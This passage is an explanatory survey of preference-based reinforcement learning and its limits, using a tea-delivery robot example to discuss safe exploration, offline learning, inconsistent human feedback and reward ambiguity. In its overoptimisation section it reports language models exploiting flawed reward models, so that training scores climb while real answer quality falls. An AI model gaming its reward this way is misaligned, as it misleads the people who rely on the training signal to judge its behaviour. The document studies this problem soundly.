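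A person who corrects a robot by pushing it gives feedback earlier than one who judges the finished task, but the robot has already started the wrong movement. A push can still correct the height of a mug the robot is holding too high, but it comes too late if the mug is already falling.

### Meeting expectations within limits

The people who pushed the arm thought the learning version understood them better, but they didn't find it any more predictable, so a robot can learn what people want and still surprise them. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which a robot does what people expect but their expectations may be unsafe.

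Their method, SEPS, uses a score for how well a behaviour matches the user's expectations. A system could learn this score much as it learns preferences, by showing people two behaviours and asking which one they would expect. The robot then solves this problem:

maximise the average expectation score
subject to average task return ≥ d₀ and average safety cost ≤ d₁

This is constrained learning with the task reward as a constraint instead of the objective, so the engineers set both the lowest return and the highest cost they will accept.

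Suppose the tea robot's user has come to expect route A but dislikes it. Route A has an expectation score of 0.9 and a return of 10. Route B, behind the sofa, has a score of 0.4 and a return of 8, and route C, through the hall, has a score of 0.6 and a return of 4. A robot that had to settle on one route and chose only by expectation score would take A and keep crossing. If the minimum return d₀ is 7, C is too slow. If the engineers also count crossings and set the limit d₁ to zero, A is ruled out too, and the robot takes B. It takes the route the user wants only because the engineers knew about the crossings and limited them.

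In one simulation, the user expected the robot to stay away from fragile vases but didn't know about some hazardous areas. Robots that followed these expectations without a safety limit drove through the hazards, while SEPS avoided both the vases and the hazards. In another simulation, the user expected the robot to press two buttons before going to its goal. In the paper's example run, SEPS pressed one, a compromise between the user's expectations and a quick trip. The algorithm is designed to stay within the limits during training as well, but it relies on approximations and sometimes has to correct a policy that breaks a limit.

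Hanni and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that helped set a table. The user expected it to put the cups down close to him, but a glass (an empty plastic bottle in the demonstration) stood in the way, and the arm would have knocked it over. With SEPS, the arm gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup where the user expected it. An earlier method that also tried to meet expectations picked up the glass and moved it first, which took more movements. In all these tests, the researchers assumed the robot already had the expectation score, so they did not test whether it could learn the score by asking.

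## What does learning from preferences still not guarantee?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that comparisons reveal differences in reward only among the behaviours they cover. Suppose the tea robot's user has compared routes A and B but has never judged a trip through the curtain next to the kitchen. The reward model still scores that trip, because a neural network produces a number for any input, but the score is a guess. In the usual procedure, the robot has to make the trip before anybody can judge it. Preference learning therefore has its own exploration problem, because the robot has to find out what people think of its actions as well as what the actions do.

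### A bonus for disagreement

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called RUNE that explores for this purpose. It trains three reward models on the same answers, each from different random starting weights. The three tend to agree about behaviour that people have judged often and to differ about the rest. The agent then maximises

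r = (mean of the three scores) + βₜ × (their standard deviation)

where βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ. The weight β₀ was 0.05 in the experiments, and ρ is a small number that makes the bonus fade as training goes on. The bonus leads the agent to behaviour the reward models are unsure about, so the next questions can cover it.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on a simulated robot arm, with five runs for each result. A program answered the questions according to the true reward. These are the success rates with the smaller number of questions they tried for each task:

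| Task | Questions | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Closing a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

The bonus never lowered the success rate in the reported comparisons, but five runs is a small sample. The 80% success rate for closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which one complete failure in five runs would produce.

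The bonus can also lead the robot towards behaviour its user would reject. Suppose all three models score route B at 0.50, while their scores for the curtain are 0.98, 0.68 and −0.22. The curtain's mean score is 0.48, so without a bonus the robot takes route B. The standard deviation of the curtain's scores is 0.51, which gives a bonus of about 0.026 and raises its total to 0.506. The robot then goes through the curtain, and much of the bonus comes from the one model that scored it badly.

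A cautious engineer would instead penalise disagreement among reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) includes a version that uses the lowest score any of several reward models gives. A robot with that rule would avoid the curtain, so nobody would judge a trip through it, and the robot would never learn about a safe corridor behind it. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the agent explore, but only within a set of policies learned from stored data. RUNE has no such restriction, and its tests did not measure how often the arm did something a person would have stopped.

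### A limit that holds throughout training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim to make a language model more helpful while keeping its harmlessness above set limits. Constrained learning with an adjustable penalty can break such limits before it converges. Chen and colleagues require every policy that runs during training to meet all the limits, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm runs only to find out which way to change the policy. The limits apply to a policy's average harmlessness, so a single answer can still be harmful.

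Their method, ZO-LBPG, doesn't train a reward model. It maximises

helpfulness + η Σ ln(margin)

where each margin is the distance between the policy's average harmlessness and one of the limits. The logarithm pushes the policy away from a limit with a force proportional to η/margin. With η = 0.1, the force is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 20 at a margin of 0.005. Each round has three steps:

1. Evaluators say whether the current policy's answers are harmless. The algorithm estimates each margin from the share who say yes, and subtracts an allowance for error.
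2. The algorithm nudges the policy's parameters in many random directions. Evaluators compare the answers before and after each nudge, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both versions use the same random draws, which makes the effect of the nudge easier to see.
3. The algorithm moves the policy in the direction that looks best. It keeps the step short enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

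Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs stays within the limits. The main assumptions are these:

- Engineers start with a policy that already meets every limit with some room to spare.
- They know how fast helpfulness and harmlessness can change as the parameters change.
- Near the limits, some change to the policy always improves every small margin at once.
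- The chance that an evaluator calls an answer harmless depends in a known way on how harmless it is.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept. It allows for random mistakes, which average out over many evaluators, but not for mistakes that evaluators share. If nobody notices a certain kind of harm, the algorithm will estimate that the policy is well within the limit when it actually exceeds it.

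The experiments are limited, but they support the theory. In a small artificial problem with three limits, a method with an adjustable penalty broke a limit in about two-thirds of its training rounds, and ZO-LBPG never did. In a second experiment, the methods adjusted eight parameters of a language model over 300 rounds. The penalty method was over the limit in 43.5% of rounds, while ZO-LBPG stayed within it throughout. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the penalty method reached 2.94.

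A program simulated all the evaluators. In the language-model test, each round used 256 judgements on each of 1,024 answers, and 256 on each of two questions about each of 512 pairs. Over 300 rounds, that is about 157 million judgements, which would take people 131,000 hours at three seconds each. Greater precision requires far more, because halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term in the theoretical number of questions by 256. The result proves that such a guarantee is possible, but no household could supply that many judgements.

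### Learning from recordings

Engineers can avoid trial and error during training by collecting all the behaviour and all the answers beforehand. In Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, people look at pairs of recorded clips. They say which clip does the task better and, separately, whether each one is safe. The method, PreSa, then learns a policy without first learning a reward. It gives each clip the score

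ψ = β Σ ln[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

where π is the new policy, π_ref is a policy that imitates the recordings, and the sum runs over the actions in the clip. The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the old one to behave as in the clip. Training raises the scores of preferred clips, under a constraint that pushes safe clips above the average score and unsafe clips below it. For example, if β is 1, the average score is zero and the new policy is half as likely to take each of an unsafe clip's five actions, the clip scores −3.5. PreSa counts it as 97% correctly classified.

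Trained on 10,000 pairs labelled by a program, PreSa stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. A competing method that first learned separate models of reward and cost did so on fewer than a third. But on one of the seven tasks PreSa failed, which involved a hopping robot, the cost was almost six times the limit. More data didn't always help. On a task in which a four-legged robot runs in circles, the cost stayed above three times the limit whether PreSa had 100 pairs or 10,000.

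Gong and colleagues also used people's answers about two simulated driving tasks. Human evaluators who didn't know which method produced each drive rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 63% of the rival's and 77% of those by a version trained on overall preferences without safety labels. So a learner that had no accidents in training still drove unsafely in about one drive in seven.

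Such failures happen partly because a trained policy encounters situations the recordings barely cover. *SMAC* (2026) describes how this causes errors in methods that learn action values. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimate in the next state, which may belong to an action that nobody recorded. Suppose no recording shows the robot going through the curtain, the stairs behind it make the true value −100, and the network's estimate is 12. That is higher than route B's 8, so the robot chooses the curtain. A robot that learned by trial would correct the estimate after one fall, but this robot first goes through the curtain in the user's home, after training has ended.

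Small errors can also add up. *RENEW* (2026) notes that errors compound in situations the data covers poorly when the agent can't collect new data to correct them. If each step has a 1% chance of taking the robot somewhere unfamiliar, this will happen at least once on 39% of 50-step trips.

Engineers can keep the policy close to the recordings, as PreSa does, or lower the estimates for actions the recordings don't contain. Both methods make the robot depend more on whoever made the recordings. If every recorded delivery used route A, a robot that stays close to the recordings will keep crossing in front of the television.

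### Inconsistent answers and hidden flaws

The preferences people state may be unreliable even for familiar behaviour. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one widely used dataset, the typical annotator's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in more than half of the pairs they rated. Some of those prompts may have differed in important ways, so this figure could overstate the inconsistency.

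With enough answers, random mistakes rarely reverse a preference, but they make it look weaker. If fatigue lowers the share of comparisons in which the user picks route B from 95% to 68%, route B's lead over route A falls from 2.9 points to 0.75. If the same user answers questions about speed more carefully, the robot will put too little weight on the blocked screen and cross to save a few seconds.

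Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analyses this kind of uneven attention. If P is the probability that someone chooses the first option, the model is

ln[ P / (1 − P) ] = η + β × (difference in value)

Here β measures how closely the person examines this comparison, and η is a habit such as picking whichever option comes first. With no such habit, an even split can mean either that the two deliveries are equally good or that β is close to zero, for example because nobody noticed the tray dripping onto a power socket behind the sofa. The usual reward model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

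Xing constructs a case in which most people prefer the better behaviour in every comparison, but the learned ranking is still wrong. Three behaviours, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0. People look closely when they compare B with C but less closely when A is involved, perhaps because A's clips come from a bad camera angle. With one choice of Xing's numbers, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's clear win over C raises its score above A's, despite A's two narrow wins, so the robot learns to do B. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not change the scores.

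Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, fit this account. Xing found that chatbot A's margin over B plus B's margin over C doesn't reliably equal A's margin over C, and the mismatch is larger than chance would explain. No single score for each chatbot can therefore reproduce the margins. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

### Several rewards that fit the same answers

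Even if people answered every comparison perfectly, their answers would not identify one true reward. *UBP2* (2026) points out that multiple reward functions would lead to the same choices.

For the tea robot, one such function might subtract 5 points for blocking the screen, and another might add 5 points for passing behind the sofa. Both give route B the same lead over route A, so they fit the user's answers equally well. But if the user is reading in the bedroom and asks for tea there, a robot with the first function goes straight to the bedroom, while a robot with the second goes round the sofa first if the detour takes less than five seconds. Questions about deliveries to the living room can't show which function the robot has learned, so somebody has to think of asking about the bedroom.

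People's choices between responses can also leave the strength of their preferences undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that give each response an average score and a spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proves that two additional reference points, or anchors, for each response would determine both the average and the spread.

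### When training exploits the reward model

A reward model can be right about almost everything people have compared and still be dangerous to maximise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that has three possible answers. The model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and people would accept them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

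Suppose the reward model scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, because the third has a confident tone that it overrates. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ means stronger training:

| Strength of training | Share of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |
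| λ = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Light training helps because it mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, but strong training concentrates probability on the one answer that the reward model scores incorrectly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same improvement followed by decline as the usual result of optimising a fixed reward model, and calls it overoptimisation.

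*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the effect in language models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical test, the training score and an independent score rose together at first. The independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

### Other people and later wishes

If the tea robot's user always picks route B and their partner always picks route A, their pooled answers split evenly, so the two routes get equal scores. The robot then acts as if the household had no preference, although each person does.

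Choosing comparisons carefully can also backfire when the answers come from people who want different things. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a method that picks the most informative comparisons. When many people gave the answers, this method could do worse than picking comparisons at random. The researchers think this is probably because the answers reflected several different sets of preferences, while the method is designed for those of one person.

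A single person's answers can also change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions over several sessions within about two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, more often for harder choices. For people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, models trained on their answers became less accurate over time.

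Some of these changes may have come from reflection, which a system should follow, and others from fatigue, which it should ignore. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone don't show how or why a person changed. The tea robot has the same problem if its user picks route B 20 times and then route A five times. With all 25 answers weighted equally, B still leads by ln(20/5), or 1.4 points. If the user has stopped watching television, that estimate is out of date. Counting only the last five answers would let the robot adapt quickly, but a week of careless answers could then also change its route.

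### Does it help to keep asking?

The best reply to these objections is that a robot can keep asking people for their preferences after the first round, say what it is unsure about, and correct its reward model as mistakes appear.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated questioning on language models. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and then trained the language model again. A larger reward model made the comparisons in place of human judges. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round, and combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But most methods gained little after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. An earlier analysis, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), predicted a gain proportional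 to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from two rounds to four would help only as much as going from one to two.

Better questions can make each answer more useful. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a system that starts with a person's demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee. The system checks which features the person controlled consistently, such as the distance to a laptop, and which they neglected, such as the distance to people. It keeps what it learned about the controlled features and discards its conclusions about the neglected ones. It then shows the person two movements that differ mainly in a neglected feature and asks them to concentrate on that feature when choosing.

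In simulation, this starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with people, the better starting point and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both helped more. Xing argues that choosing informative questions can't make up for people's inattention. Merker and colleagues' explanation addresses this problem by telling people where to look.

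However, their system can name only features on its list. If blocking the television isn't on the list, the robot can't report uncertainty about it. Reward models can also agree with one another and still be wrong. If the user overlooked the dripping tray in every clip, all the models learned from the same mistaken answers and may all rate the delivery as good with high confidence.

Asking also takes people's time. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, calculates that comparing every pair of 18 robot settings takes 153 questions, and proposes letting users describe what they want in their own words. *CRED* (2026), which designs more informative comparisons for robots, asked each participant only six questions per task, and people found its questions easier to judge than those of other methods. Dennler and colleagues' participants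 took 27 seconds to choose the best of three signals. If the tea robot asked six questions a week and each took that long, its user would spend about two hours and twenty minutes a year answering. That may be acceptable for one chore, but for 30 chores the user would spend about 70 hours a year.
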